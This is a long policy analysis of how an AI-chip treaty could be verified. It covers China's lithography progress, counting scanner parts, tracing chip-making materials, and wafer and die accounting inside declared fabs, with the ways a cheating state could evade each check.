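The most careful public forecast is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in 2026 with The Substrate. For DUV, one method matches China's best machine, Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype, to ASML's machines of 2007 and adds the time that progress took from there. ASML's first 7 nm-capable model came 8 years later and TSMC's commercial 7 nm production 11 years later, which gives 2033 to 2036. The other method counts forward from milestones in SMEE's history, using the time the whole industry took, and gives 2032 to 2038. For EUV, the two methods together give 2037 to 2044.

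Others expect faster progress. *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that the bank UBS expects China's immersion machines to reach high-volume production between about 2028 and 2031, but doubts that China will have EUV tools within a decade. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project objects that "pre-commercial" could describe ASML's EUV tools at any time from 2006 to 2019.

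| | Sceptical reading | Optimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 7 nm-capable and in large-scale use in the mid-2030s | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 |
| EUV | Commercial use around 2040 | Working chips between 2028 and 2030 |
| Shenzhen prototype | Crude, and dependent on salvaged parts | Produced light years earlier than analysts expected |
| Langdao Silex source | A tenth of the power needed, shown to attract funding | 90% Chinese parts, on sale in three to five years |

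Part of the disagreement is about definitions. UBS puts China about where ASML was in 2004, even further back than the AI Futures Project does. ASML shipped its first immersion machine that year and had several models in volume production by 2009, so two to five years is plausible for an immersion scanner of some kind. That estimate doesn't necessarily apply to a scanner that can make 7 nm chips in quantity.

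There is good reason to think China could move faster than ASML did. It knows which approaches worked, and can skip the xenon plasma that ASML tried before tin. It can hire ASML's former staff, hack its suppliers and take apart the scanners it already owns. AI systems can write much of the software, which runs to millions of lines in an EUV machine. However, China's suppliers have less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf, the German company that makes the lasers for ASML's EUV source. Its fabs may also struggle to tell whether the scanner caused a bad wafer. The state also missed its target of domestic immersion machines before 2025 by about a year and a half. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists that target and another of EUV machines before 2030.

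The sceptics also doubt the announcements. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), thinks China may be trying to persuade the United States and its allies to ease export controls. He recalls that a Chinese DUV machine also drew attention earlier but, as far as he knows, has never gone into mass production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* adds that local governments, universities and companies exaggerate because good news brings recognition and money from Beijing. In March 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a rumor that China would start trial production of EUV machines that year, but no one has confirmed that it did.

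This is a convincing reason to discount Langdao Silex, but it doesn't apply to the Shenzhen prototype, which nobody announced and the government worked to hide. Discounting public claims as hype gives an observer no estimate of the projects a state prefers not to mention, which would include a treaty violation.

Even the sceptical dates give verifiers limited reassurance, because they refer to large-scale commercial use. The AI Futures Project deliberately excludes machines that make only a few working chips under controlled conditions. A cheater could use a machine from the period between that stage and commercial success, which lasted more than a decade for ASML's EUV tools.

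### Etching, deposition and other ways to print

China's toolmakers are much stronger outside lithography. The memory maker YMTC bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before export restrictions hit it in 2022, and TrendForce reports that it is now moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese tools. According to James, Chinese toolmakers also now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, but this is weaker evidence because KLA mainly sells inspection and measurement instruments.

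These tools can also compensate for a weak scanner. In the film-on-sidewall technique, the film's thickness sets the spacing, so the most precise work moves from the scanner, where China is weakest, to deposition and etching, where it is strongest. A hidden production line could therefore buy much of its equipment besides the scanner from Chinese companies whose sales no foreign government sees.

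Some proposed alternatives would avoid conventional scanners. The city government of Hangzhou announced an electron-beam machine called Xizhi, with a claimed line width of 8 nm. It needs no photomask because it draws the pattern directly on the wafer, point by point. The drawing time is t = D·A/I, where D is the electric charge the coating needs per unit of area, A is the area to expose and I is the beam current. At 30 microcoulombs per square centimeter and 10 nanoamperes, exposing half of a 300 mm wafer takes 12 days per layer. Machines with many beams are faster, but CSIS is right that the method suits research and making photomasks. A secret fab could use it to make its own masks instead of ordering them from a mask shop.

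Nanoimprint, which presses a patterned stamp into the coating, is a more realistic threat. Since 2023 Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine that can print lines as narrow as 14 nm. It needs neither a powerful light source nor a projection lens. But the stamp touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can spoil the print and may damage the stamp, and a damaged stamp repeats the flaw on every later die. Memory chips can tolerate such flaws better than large processor dies because they have many spare cells. Yields for AI processors would probably be very poor, though a fab could use nanoimprint for only a few layers.

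Chinese researchers are also working on other EUV sources. A group in Harbin makes the light with an electrical discharge, and a Tsinghua University group wants to use a particle accelerator and has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. TechInsights judges in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* that discharge sources are cost-effective for inspecting chips and that synchrotrons, a type of accelerator, are impractical for manufacturing. An accelerator would also need a large, unusual building, making it a poor choice for a secret fab unless the state could pass the building off as a physics laboratory.

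### Counting parts at the toolmakers

The MIRI draft may not cover scanners that China builds for itself. Its consensus rule applies to trade between countries, and a Shanghai toolmaker selling to a Shanghai fab doesn't export anything.

The simplest replacement for foreign sales records is to inspect the toolmakers. Each state would declare every site that assembles scanners, including laboratories with prototypes. Inspectors would watch the exits of the assembly halls and add each finished machine to the register. Watching the exits is feasible because a scanner leaves in many large crates. This would be light work at China's current output, one machine every two or three weeks in 2027.

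Watching declared assembly halls would not reveal a hidden one, so inspectors also need to count parts. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, far too many to inspect. But every scanner needs all of its essential parts, so a complete count of just one type of part limits the number of hidden machines. For projection lenses, the limit is

H ≤ P + R − I − K

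where H is the number of hidden scanners, P is lenses made, R is lenses removed from old scanners, I is lenses installed in newly registered machines, and K is lenses in storage or destroyed in front of inspectors. If China's lens makers produced 30 and fabs removed 10, while inspectors found 25 installed and 12 in storage, at most three hidden scanners could exist.

Projection optics are the best part to count because they are slow to make, hard to replace and made in few places. Changchun is the obvious place to start for EUV mirrors, but the source of lenses for the immersion machines is less clear. Counting lasers and wafer stages provides a useful cross-check. Beijing Keyi Hongyuan makes lasers for DUV scanners, and Beijing U-Precision makes wafer stages. A cheater who wanted a complete secret scanner would have to get all of these suppliers to falsify their records consistently, or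 duplicate each supplier.

Counting lenses would also catch machines that fabs assemble from salvaged parts, if the register lists old scanners' lenses separately. It would miss nanoimprint machines, so inspectors would need to list those directly.

China would object strongly to inspections, because its optics institutes also work on satellites and military equipment, and a foreign inspector in the polishing shop could learn a great deal. Inspectors could instead just count finished lens assemblies as they leave the site, but they would then have to trust that none left by another exit. China might accept more if ASML, Nikon, Zeiss and ASML's laser subsidiary Cymer came under the same rules. Those companies also have secrets to protect, so both sides would have reason to keep the inspections narrow.

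Counting China's immersion machines gets harder the later inspectors start. Under the reported plan, China would have built about 25 by the end of 2027 and, at 20 a year after that, about 85 by the end of 2030. Inspectors who arrived then would have to reconstruct the whole production history from the toolmakers' own records, with no foreign company's records to check them against. Even a small error would matter, because a hidden line needs only one or two machines.

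A state could also avoid toolmakers and have a small team build two or three scanners by hand from salvaged parts, as the Shenzhen team did with its prototype. Those machines would work poorly. The defense against them is to count old ASML and Nikon scanners and their major components, so the older register remains necessary.

### How long such work stays hidden

The Shenzhen project gives some idea of how well a state can hide toolmaking. Recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use those names with colleagues, some of whom they already knew from ASML. Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Employees on the semiconductor teams often slept at work during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks had restricted access to phones.

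China began recruiting foreign-trained chip experts in 2019, and the AI Futures Project dates serious EUV work to about 2021. The public learned of China's EUV prototype in December 2025, four to six years after the work began and most of a year after the prototype first ran. In April 2025, when it was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may have been right about a commercial machine, but his remark gave no hint that a prototype existed. Aishengna stayed obscure for three years, even though it was in the company register.

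Some evidence of the project was public all along. A team led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months, and the Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers in March 2025. This evidence showed only that China was working on EUV, which was already well known. The machine's existence, location and performance became public only when people with knowledge of the project revealed them.

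Governments may have known about the laboratory before it was publicly reported. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting staff from Western high-tech companies, and a spy agency that had found the laboratory would have had reasons to keep quiet. The delay in public reporting is therefore an upper limit on how long governments were unaware of the project. It may still understate how long a secret toolmaker could last, because only projects that leaked are known, and because the Shenzhen effort involved thousands of engineers across the country, many more than a state would need to assemble a few immersion scanners.

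## Materials, spare parts and other equipment as evidence

A secret line with Chinese-made scanners would not appear in foreign sales records, but its operator would have to keep buying supplies and spare parts, because fabs use up coatings, gases and polishing fluids and their machines wear out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists procurement monitoring among the methods that reach beyond declared sites. Under the stricter nuclear inspection agreements, states report their exports of listed equipment, and an AI agreement could require similar reports for chip materials. These reports would help only if some materials point to advanced chipmaking in particular and a small line buys enough of them to be noticed.

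Extremely pure materials are a good sign of chipmaking. Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues (2025) found in *Purer than pure* that no other industry comes close to the purity that fabs require. Drug makers are the nearest, but they measure impurities in parts per million or billion, while fabs measure them in parts per trillion. A few materials are exceptions, including copper and neon, for which chip grade is hardly purer than what other industries buy. Purity is a much weaker sign of the node. The industry's standard grades A to C cover features down to 90 nm, and stricter grades cover everything smaller, so a 28 nm fab and a 7 nm fab both buy the stricter grades.

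The table gives rough figures for a 7 nm-class process without EUV.

| Input | Main suppliers outside China | What it points to | Use | Keeps for | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion photoresist | Tokyo Ohka, JSR, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | About 40 nm and below | 40–200 ml per wafer | 6–12 months, chilled | Small but growing |
| Mask blanks and protective films | Hoya, Shin-Etsu, AGC, Mitsui Chemicals | EUV types: 7 nm and below | About 80 masks per chip design | Years | Mostly older types |
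| Polished 300 mm wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic | Modern fabs in general | 1, plus test wafers | About a year | Growing |
| Etching and cleaning gases | Resonac, Kanto Denka, SK Specialty | Chip and display plants | 1–5 kg of nitrogen trifluoride per wafer | Years | Large |
| Metal and insulator precursors | Merck, Air Liquide, Entegris, Adeka | Some types: 28 nm and below | Grams per wafer for the rarest | 6–24 months | Partial |
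| Polishing slurries | Entegris, Fujimi, Resonac | Chip plants in general | A few liters per wafer | 6–12 months | Large |
| Inspection tools | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | Best models: advanced nodes | A few machines per line | Ten years or more | Weak at advanced nodes |
| Spare parts | The toolmakers | The exact machine | Depends on running hours | Mostly years | Partial |

### What each purchase reveals

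Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating spread on a wafer before each exposure, is the most useful of these materials to an inspector. Each type responds to a particular wavelength, so a display plant or an old fab has no use for resist made for immersion scanners. According to Huxiu's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the four Japanese companies in the table control 90% of the market for advanced resists. They develop each formula with the fab that will use it, and the formula differs between logic and memory and even between layers of the same chip. A buyer who ordered the full set for a 7 nm-class logic process would therefore reveal a great deal about what it planned to make.

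The type of photoresist in a single order is weaker evidence than the amount a fab buys. Each multi-patterning exposure prints lines only slightly closer together than the wires of a 28 nm chip, so a good 28 nm resist may nearly do for the 7 nm class. But each exposure needs its own coating of resist, and a 28 nm wafer gets perhaps ten immersion exposures, compared with about 40 at 7 nm. A fab that declares 28 nm production but buys four times the resist it needs would have to explain the excess.

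A secret chip line would need too few masks to be detected by volume. Each mask is made from a blank, a coated quartz plate 15 cm square. A set of masks lasts for years at low output, so a secret line that made one chip could manage with a hundred or so blanks, which would fit in a van. An inspector who found a finished set could identify the chip, because the masks carry the design. EUV blanks are easier to interpret than other blanks because they have a mirror coating that no other lithography needs, and Hoya and AGC make nearly all of them.

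Wafers, by contrast, come from few sources and in enormous volumes. Roussilhe and colleagues count only 35 factories worldwide that can make single-crystal wafers. They also put China's share of that market at almost nothing, though Chinese companies such as Eswin now sell 300 mm wafers in quantity. A line that processes 1,700 wafers a month needs 20,400 a year, plus test wafers. The 20,400 weigh less than three tonnes and would fit in one shipping container. SMIC could use the same area of silicon in little more than a day.

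The gases are even less informative, because chip and display plants buy thousands of tonnes of them. Precursors, the vapors from which deposition machines grow films, are more specific. Hafnium compounds, for instance, suggest that a plant is making logic chips at about 28 nm or below, or modern memory. But a production line needs so little of them that a competent state laboratory could supply it. Slurries, the abrasive liquids that polish each layer flat, are bulky and don't keep well, but the Chinese company Anji already makes many of them.

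### A balance for photoresist

The yearly demand of a hidden line for immersion resist is

V = 12 × W × n × v

where W is wafer starts a month, n is the number of immersion coatings per wafer and v is the volume the fab pours for each coating. The last term is the uncertain one. Li, Lehmann and Greene (2005), in *Evaluation of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size*, cut consumption to 0.4–0.5 ml per coating for thin resists. Training slides by Peterson, from an American research center on cleaner chipmaking, give about 5 ml on a 200 mm wafer. Most of it never stays on the wafer. The lithography expert Chris Mack told Semiconductor Engineering, for *Improving EUV Process Efficiency*, that maybe 70–90% of the resist spins off and goes down the drain. A range of 1–5 ml is reasonable for a 300 mm wafer.

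| | 300 wafers a month | 1,700 wafers a month | 5,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coatings a year (n = 40) | 144,000 | 816,000 | 2.4 million |
| Resist a year at 1 ml | 144 liters | 816 liters | 2,400 liters |
| Resist a year at 5 ml | 720 liters | 4,080 liters | 12,000 liters |
| Nitrogen trifluoride at 1 kg a wafer | 3.6 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 60 tonnes |

A liter of resist weighs about a kilogram, so the largest entry in the table is about 12 tonnes. Chinese customs figures collected by Huxiu show imports of 8,924 tonnes of photoresist from Japan in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 21,400 tonnes a year. The largest entry is 0.06% of that annual figure. Imports rose by 463 tonnes between February and March alone.

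Most of that tonnage, however, must be cheaper resist for displays and other uses. In 2018 South Korea paid Japan an average of $150 a kilogram for photoresist. At that price, China's imports from Japan alone would cost $3.2 billion a year, about as much as the world spends on resist for chips. China spent $771 million on chip resist in 2024, which would buy about 5,000 tonnes at the Korean price. The four tonnes for the 1,700-wafer line would still be less than a tenth of a percent of that.

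Even if customs officers could distinguish immersion resist from other resists, the 1,700-wafer line would raise demand for it by no more than the line's small share of China's advanced capacity. The actual increase would be smaller, because 28 nm fabs and memory makers also buy immersion resist. According to Huxiu, China's resist market grew by 42% in 2024, so an extra few percent would not stand out.

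The gas balance is no better. Basu Roy and colleagues use coefficients that imply about 4.5 kg of chamber-cleaning gas per 7 nm-class wafer, compared with 1 kg in the table. At that rate, the 1,700-wafer line would use 92 tonnes a year, less than 1% of the more than 10,000 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride that a single Chinese supplier, Peric, can make.

The result is different where normal demand is close to zero. A country with no modern fab has no reason to import even 144 liters of immersion resist. EUV resist in China is a similar case, since China has no imported EUV machines. A line that made 300 wafers a month with 14 EUV exposures each would need 50–250 liters a year. The market research firm TECHCET, cited in Semiconductor Digest, estimated that the world used 35,000 liters of EUV resist in 2021, worth $51 million, or about $1,460 a liter. At that price, the line's yearly supply would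 cost less than $400,000. Spending that small would probably go unnoticed, but repeated deliveries to a Chinese buyer would need an explanation. Work at a prototype laboratory could explain them, at least for a while.

### South Korea under Japan's 2019 controls

Japan's 2019 export restrictions tested how quickly South Korea's chip industry could replace imported materials. That July, Japan began to require a separate license for every shipment to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (for etching and cleaning) and fluorinated polyimide (a film used mainly in displays). Japan made 92% of the world's photoresist, 70% of its hydrogen fluoride and 94% of its fluorinated polyimide, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Limit Damage from the Japan–South Korea Trade Dispute*. Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*, reported fears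 in the industry that licenses might take three months and that Korean fabs might shut down while they waited. Japan approved the first shipments in August.

Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimate that Japan's export controls cut its exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8%, but they found no such fall in photoresist. A year after the controls began, Asia Business Daily's *[One Year After Japan's Export Restrictions] No Major Damage Reported* reported little harm to Korean industry. Monthly imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had dropped from $5.29 million to $680,000, and Korean companies such as Soulbrain had started making it. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, found that companies able to make the restricted materials added production capacity but did not spend more on research. These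 companies probably already knew how to make the materials but had lacked a reason to.

A state that lost its foreign supply of hydrogen fluoride would therefore be short of it for a year at most, and afterward outsiders could infer little about its output from its imports. Whether the same is true of photoresist is an open question, because Korea never had to do without it. Korea bought 88% of its photoresist from Japan in 2018.

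The Korean data also suggest that customs officers can use price to identify advanced photoresist but not high-purity hydrogen fluoride. Photoresist from Japan cost $150 a kilogram, while photoresist from China cost about $5, so price separates the advanced kind from the rest quite well. Hydrogen fluoride cost about the same from both countries, at $1.77 a kilogram from Japan and $1.86 from China, even though Japan was known for the purity of its product.

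For a hidden line, stockpiles matter more than substitutes. South Korea's chipmakers start more than a million wafers a month, so three months of their supplies would last a line of 1,700 wafers a month for well over a century, if they did not degrade. Gases and spare masks keep well, and a state could fill a warehouse with them before it signed an agreement. Resist is harder to stockpile because its ingredients slowly react and form particles. An operator could use old resist and accept more defects, or store the more stable ingredients separately and mix them as needed. Even so, a line that ran for five years would probably have to obtain fresh resist several times.

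Fabs can also buy less of a material by recycling it. When the conflict in Ukraine cut the supply of neon for lithography lasers in 2014, the price rose by 600%, and Goodman and colleagues report that chipmakers adapted their processes to recycle as much as they could. A cheater with the same recycling equipment would buy less neon than the usual rule of thumb predicts.

### Restrictions on China in 2025 and 2026

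China's position on resist resembles South Korea's, and rumors have twice suggested that Japan would exploit it. In mid-2026 a story spread on Chinese social media that all four Japanese suppliers had stopped accepting orders for their advanced resists. Huxiu checked the story against customs data and found no collapse in imports, which had stayed between 1,495 and 1,958 tonnes a month. Huxiu also traced the story to a similar one in November 2025, which Japan's government reportedly denied.

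A Taiwanese opinion piece, 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), argues that the ban is real but selective. It claims that Japan has reviewed exports of advanced resist to China case by case since November 2025, with each review taking up to 90 days, and that new orders for 193 nm resist have almost stopped. The source is weak because its claims come from a financial blogger and its import total for the same five months, 21,100 tonnes, is more than twice Huxiu's.

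The customs data can't disprove the claim that China's supply of its most critical coating had nearly stopped, since they don't separate advanced resist from cheap resist. If outsiders using public figures couldn't settle that question, they could not detect one extra tonne.

In September 2026, China also began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas from which fabs deposit silicon films. Beijing accuses Japanese exporters of dumping the gas and harming Chinese producers, as Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. The deposits are provisional, but they push Chinese fabs toward suppliers whose sales no foreign government can see. Ma (2026), in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?*, describes how Chinese limits on tungsten exports strain makers of chip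 materials elsewhere. Japan could therefore hardly stop supplying China without risking its own supply of materials.

### Machines and spare parts

Goodman and colleagues count more than 50 types of equipment that a fab needs. Most are weak evidence of advanced chipmaking, because a 28 nm fab has the same types of etchers and furnaces as a 7 nm one. Imports are also becoming a less reliable guide to what equipment China has. *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) reports that five large Japanese toolmakers' sales in China fell 12% in the year to March 2026, as Chinese machines began to replace theirs.

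The track, which coats wafers with resist and develops them after exposure, is one of two imported machines still worth watching. Fabs normally connect one track to each scanner, and Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of tracks. If a country has 300 registered immersion scanners and 310 tracks built to work with them, inspectors should ask about the extra ten tracks, though some will be spares. The comparison would also help find domestically made scanners, unless their owners used Chinese tracks, which the toolmaker Kingsemi now sells.

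The other is the inspection tool, which scans wafers for defects too small for ordinary microscopes. KLA has more than half of the market for inspection and measurement tools, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists inspection tools among the equipment for which China still depends on the United States and its allies. A hidden line could run without the best models, but its engineers would take longer to find out why dies fail, so a state in a hurry would want a few of the best ones.

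Spare parts can identify the machine they are for. A toolmaker can usually match an order for a laser chamber or a lens module to a serial number, so an order for a machine that the register lists as scrapped would be excellent evidence that the machine was still in use. However, such orders would be rare. An immersion laser's chamber lasts very roughly 50 billion pulses, and the 1,700-wafer line would fire about 2 billion a month, so it would need a new chamber about every two years. The operator could order it through a declared fab that owned the same model. Etchers wear out their inner parts much faster, but many third-party suppliers make replacements.

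### What suppliers should report

A treaty body would do better to collect reports on a short list of products than on every material. The list would include immersion and EUV resists, EUV mask blanks, tracks for immersion and EUV scanners, the best inspection tools, and the major parts of scanners, each of which has few makers and is hard to replace. Hydrogen fluoride, cleaning gases, neon, slurries and plain wafers sell in such large volumes that a small production line's purchases would not stand out, and their makers would resent the paperwork. Suppliers of the listed products would report the product, quantity, buyer and delivery address, but could leave out the formula, which they most want to keep secret.

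Shell buyers would be the first problem. If front companies got TSMC to make dies to order for Huawei, as alleged, one could probably deceive a distributor about who the materials are for. Advanced resist is somewhat protected because suppliers' engineers work inside their customers' fabs and would expect to see the production line. A trading company with no fab would find it hard to explain why it needed enough resist for 40 coatings.

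A working fab is the best cover for buying a hidden line's materials. On SemiAnalysis's estimate of its capacity, SMIC would use about 21,600 liters of immersion resist a year at 1 ml per coating. If it dispensed 0.96 ml while still reporting 1 ml, it would free enough resist for a hidden line processing 1,700 wafers a month. The tracks that coat the wafers log how much resist they dispense, so inspectors could compare the logs with purchases, but only at a declared fab whose logs had not been falsified.

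Chinese suppliers weaken the evidence further. Huxiu puts China's overall self-sufficiency in chip resist at about 15% in 2024, up from 5% five years earlier, and says Nanda Optoelectronics is the only Chinese company selling immersion resist for 28 nm in commercial quantities. Nanda's resist sales in 2025 were just over 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million. Even at the price of EUV resist, that is some 1,900 liters, more than double what the hidden line would need at 1 ml per coating. It is less certain that the resist is good enough for 7 nm-class work, and Huxiu has an obvious interest in Chinese success, but Nanda could already make enough resist for a treaty violation despite being too small to matter to the chip market.

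Reports from Japanese and Korean suppliers would thus be most valuable in countries that make no resist of their own, where any delivery is suspicious. In China, inspectors would also need reports from Nanda and its domestic rivals, and access to those companies' production records to check them.

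## Undeclared production inside declared fabs

A state with a declared advanced fab may not need a secret one to make undeclared chips. The declared fab provides an innocent explanation for almost everything a secret line would have to hide, so the state only has to falsify what the fab reports.

A declared fab could run extra wafers and leave them out of its books, or report working dies as scrap and keep them. Both methods require the fab's managers to cooperate. A front company can also deceive an honest fab by ordering chips under its own name for a banned buyer. The fab's books are then accurate except for where the chips end up.

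### Following a wafer through the books

Wafer accounting catches extra wafers by checking that everything entering the fab also leaves it or is still inside. For any period, the balance is

U = B + S − F − X − E

where B is the number of wafers in process at the start, S is wafer starts, F is finished wafers, X is wafers the fab scrapped along the way and E is the number in process at the end. U is the number unaccounted for. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab, so a fab that starts 10,000 a month has some 30,000 in process, and inspectors can't close the balance without counting them.

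Fabs already keep most of the records inspectors would need. Each blank wafer carries a serial number. The fab groups wafers into lots of 25, which travel in closed boxes along overhead tracks. Factory software holds the recipe for each lot, sends the box to the next machine and logs every step. In a highly automated fab, a lot that isn't in the software can hardly move. A cheater would therefore probably enter the hidden lots under a false label, such as phone processors, engineering trials or the test wafers that fabs run to check their machines. Because of this, inspectors have to count every wafer in the fab, not just those labeled as AI chips.

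Masks help to expose a false label. A fab can print an AI die only with that die's own masks, and the scanner logs which mask it loads. Inspectors could seal the declared AI masks in a cabinet between runs, but the fab might own a second set. They could recognize an AI mask without a microscope by the size of its die. A scanner prints an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, which one H100 die nearly fills but which has room for several 137 mm² phone processors. The finished wafers also look different to the naked eye, since an H100 wafer has about 63 large rectangles and a phone processor wafer has about 460 small ones. A state could disguise its AI chips by splitting them into phone-sized pieces, but it would then have to join many more pieces in packaging.

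Fab machines record how much they are used. At 40 immersion exposures per wafer, 10,000 declared wafers a month require 400,000 scanner passes, and 500 hidden wafers would add 20,000. A manager could attribute part of the excess to reprinting misaligned layers, but it would be harder to explain the same excess in the resist dispensed by the coating machines and in the laser pulses recorded by the inspectors' sealed counter.

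At the end of the line, test machines touch the contacts of every die and record which dies pass. From here on, inspectors have to account for dies as well as wafers. Each candidate die should appear as a shipped product, as stock or as scrap.

### How nuclear inspectors handle missing material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does a similar sum for uranium and plutonium. At each plant it compares

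MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

where PB is the measured stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the measured stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", and in plants that handle powders and liquids it is almost never zero. Material sticks to pipes, and every measurement has an error.

Inspectors check whether the material unaccounted for is larger than measurement error would explain. A loss has to reach about 3.3σ, where σ is the standard error of the whole balance, for inspectors to detect it 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. A large plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1% has a σ of 80 kg. It could lose about 260 kg in a year before inspectors could reliably detect the loss, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for one bomb.

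Real discrepancies in nuclear material accounts can be large. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium at its Tokai plant, about 3% of what the plant had separated since 1977. It later recalculated the shortfall as 59 kg. Nobody showed that any had been stolen. Because accounts are this imprecise, the IAEA combines them with cameras, seals and checks of the plant's layout, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes.

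Wafer counts don't need such an allowance, because wafers are whole objects with serial numbers and a fab can keep the pieces of a broken one. Die counts are less certain, because outsiders don't know what share of the dies should work. Industry sources told CSIS that 20% of SMIC's AI dies work, while the Financial Times reported 40%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included dies that work at reduced performance. If so, the 20-point gap could reflect different definitions of a working die rather than dishonesty.

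### What five points of yield can hide

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 AI-chip wafers a month, each with 63 H100-sized candidate dies, and declares a yield of 40% when the true yield is 45%.

| Dies in a year | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 7,560,000 | 7,560,000 |
| Working | 3,024,000 | 3,402,000 |
| Scrap | 4,536,000 | 4,158,000 |

The fab can hide 378,000 working dies a year. Before packaging losses, that is almost four times the target of 100,000 H100-equivalents used so far, and more than double the output of a separate secret line running 500 wafers a month at a similar yield. With Huawei's 665 mm² dies, the same five points would give 480,000 dies, enough for 240,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 185,000 H100-equivalents on paper.

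How easily inspectors would notice depends on what the fab does with the hidden dies. If they are still in the scrap bins, one in twelve declared rejects works. The chance that a random sample of n rejects contains no working die is (11/12)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 35 dies, so an afternoon of retesting would probably expose the fraud.

A careful cheater would take the good dies out first. The scrap would then be short by 378,000 dies a year, about 560 kg of silicon or 8% of its expected weight. The fab could make up the weight with plain silicon or dead phone chips, but one piece in twelve would then be fake, and the same sample of 35 would probably include one. Dead dies of the right design would pass inspection, but the fab could get 378,000 of them only by running about 900 extra wafers a month, which should show up in the wafer balance.

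Inspectors could also measure the yield directly by retesting finished wafers. If dies failed independently of each other, about 1,060 dies, or 17 wafers, would be enough to tell 45% from 40% with the error rates used above. Real wafers vary more than that. If the yield of individual wafers typically strays 12 points from the average, the number needed is

n = (3.3 × 12 / 5)² ≈ 63 wafers

If inspectors took one wafer from each of 63 of the 400 lots that the fab finishes in a month, they would detect the fraud after about 31,500 dies had gone missing.

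The fab's best defense would be to dispute which dies count as working. It could set a strict minimum speed and truthfully report slower dies as failures, even though a cheating state would salvage them. A treaty could avoid this dispute by requiring every candidate die, working or not, to be shipped to a declared buyer, held in sealed storage or crushed in front of inspectors. The fab in the example would crush up to seven tonnes of silicon a year, which is a small job.

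### Two SMIC buildings and one cleanroom

All of these calculations depend on where inspectors draw the boundary of a fab. The best-known example is a pair of SMIC fabs joined by an enclosed bridge that carries wafers between them. In their October 2024 analysis, Patel and colleagues describe the pair as one continuous cleanroom and, for production purposes, a single fab. US regulators treated them as two. One building was on the US Entity List because it worked on advanced logic for AI chips, while the other could import equipment with both advanced and ordinary uses because it ran only legacy processes.

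Patel and colleagues also describe a simpler evasion, in which a company has a tool delivered to a warehouse and later moves it to any fab it chooses. Something similar seems to have happened. CSIS's sources say that SMIC's 7 nm fab in Shanghai had enough scanners but too few American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei fab in Dongguan had been able to buy such tools legally. SiEn and Pensun had told the American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, and had denied any affiliation with Huawei. SMIC negotiated to buy the unused equipment in late 2024 and completed the purchase in early 2025. The account rests on unnamed sources, who were only "under the impression" that all of the tools had arrived.

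Export controls focus on tools, but inspectors also have to track wafers. A fab could print the hardest layers of an undeclared lot in its advanced building and do the ordinary etching and wiring next door. Inspectors who counted finished wafers only in the advanced building would miss that lot. Wafer accounting should therefore cover every building a wafer can reach without going outdoors, with a camera on each bridge between them.

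Patel and colleagues go further and recommend that regulators treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. A treaty that did this would need one wafer account for the whole country, and most of the wafers in it would be for chips that no agreement would restrict. It would be more practical to keep full accounts for the fabs that can make 14 nm chips or better and occasionally check masks at the rest, but this would give weaker assurance against a state that was content with 28 nm chips.

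### Counts, cameras and gates

Proposals for AI agreements include several kinds of inspection inside fabs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests on-site inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips or a list of authorized designs. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining sample chips midway through production, and say inspectors could stay at a fab permanently.

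Spot counts can find extra wafers with little effort. A fab that secretly starts 500 wafers a month has 1,500 of them in process, which fill 60 boxes. If the declared AI wafers fill 1,200 boxes, the hidden boxes are nearly 5% of the total, and a random check of 62 boxes has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the hidden lots are mixed into a fab with 45,000 wafer starts a month, SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC at the end of 2025, inspectors have to check about 270 boxes for the same chance. They would have to open each sampled box and look at the pattern of dies, because the label might be false.

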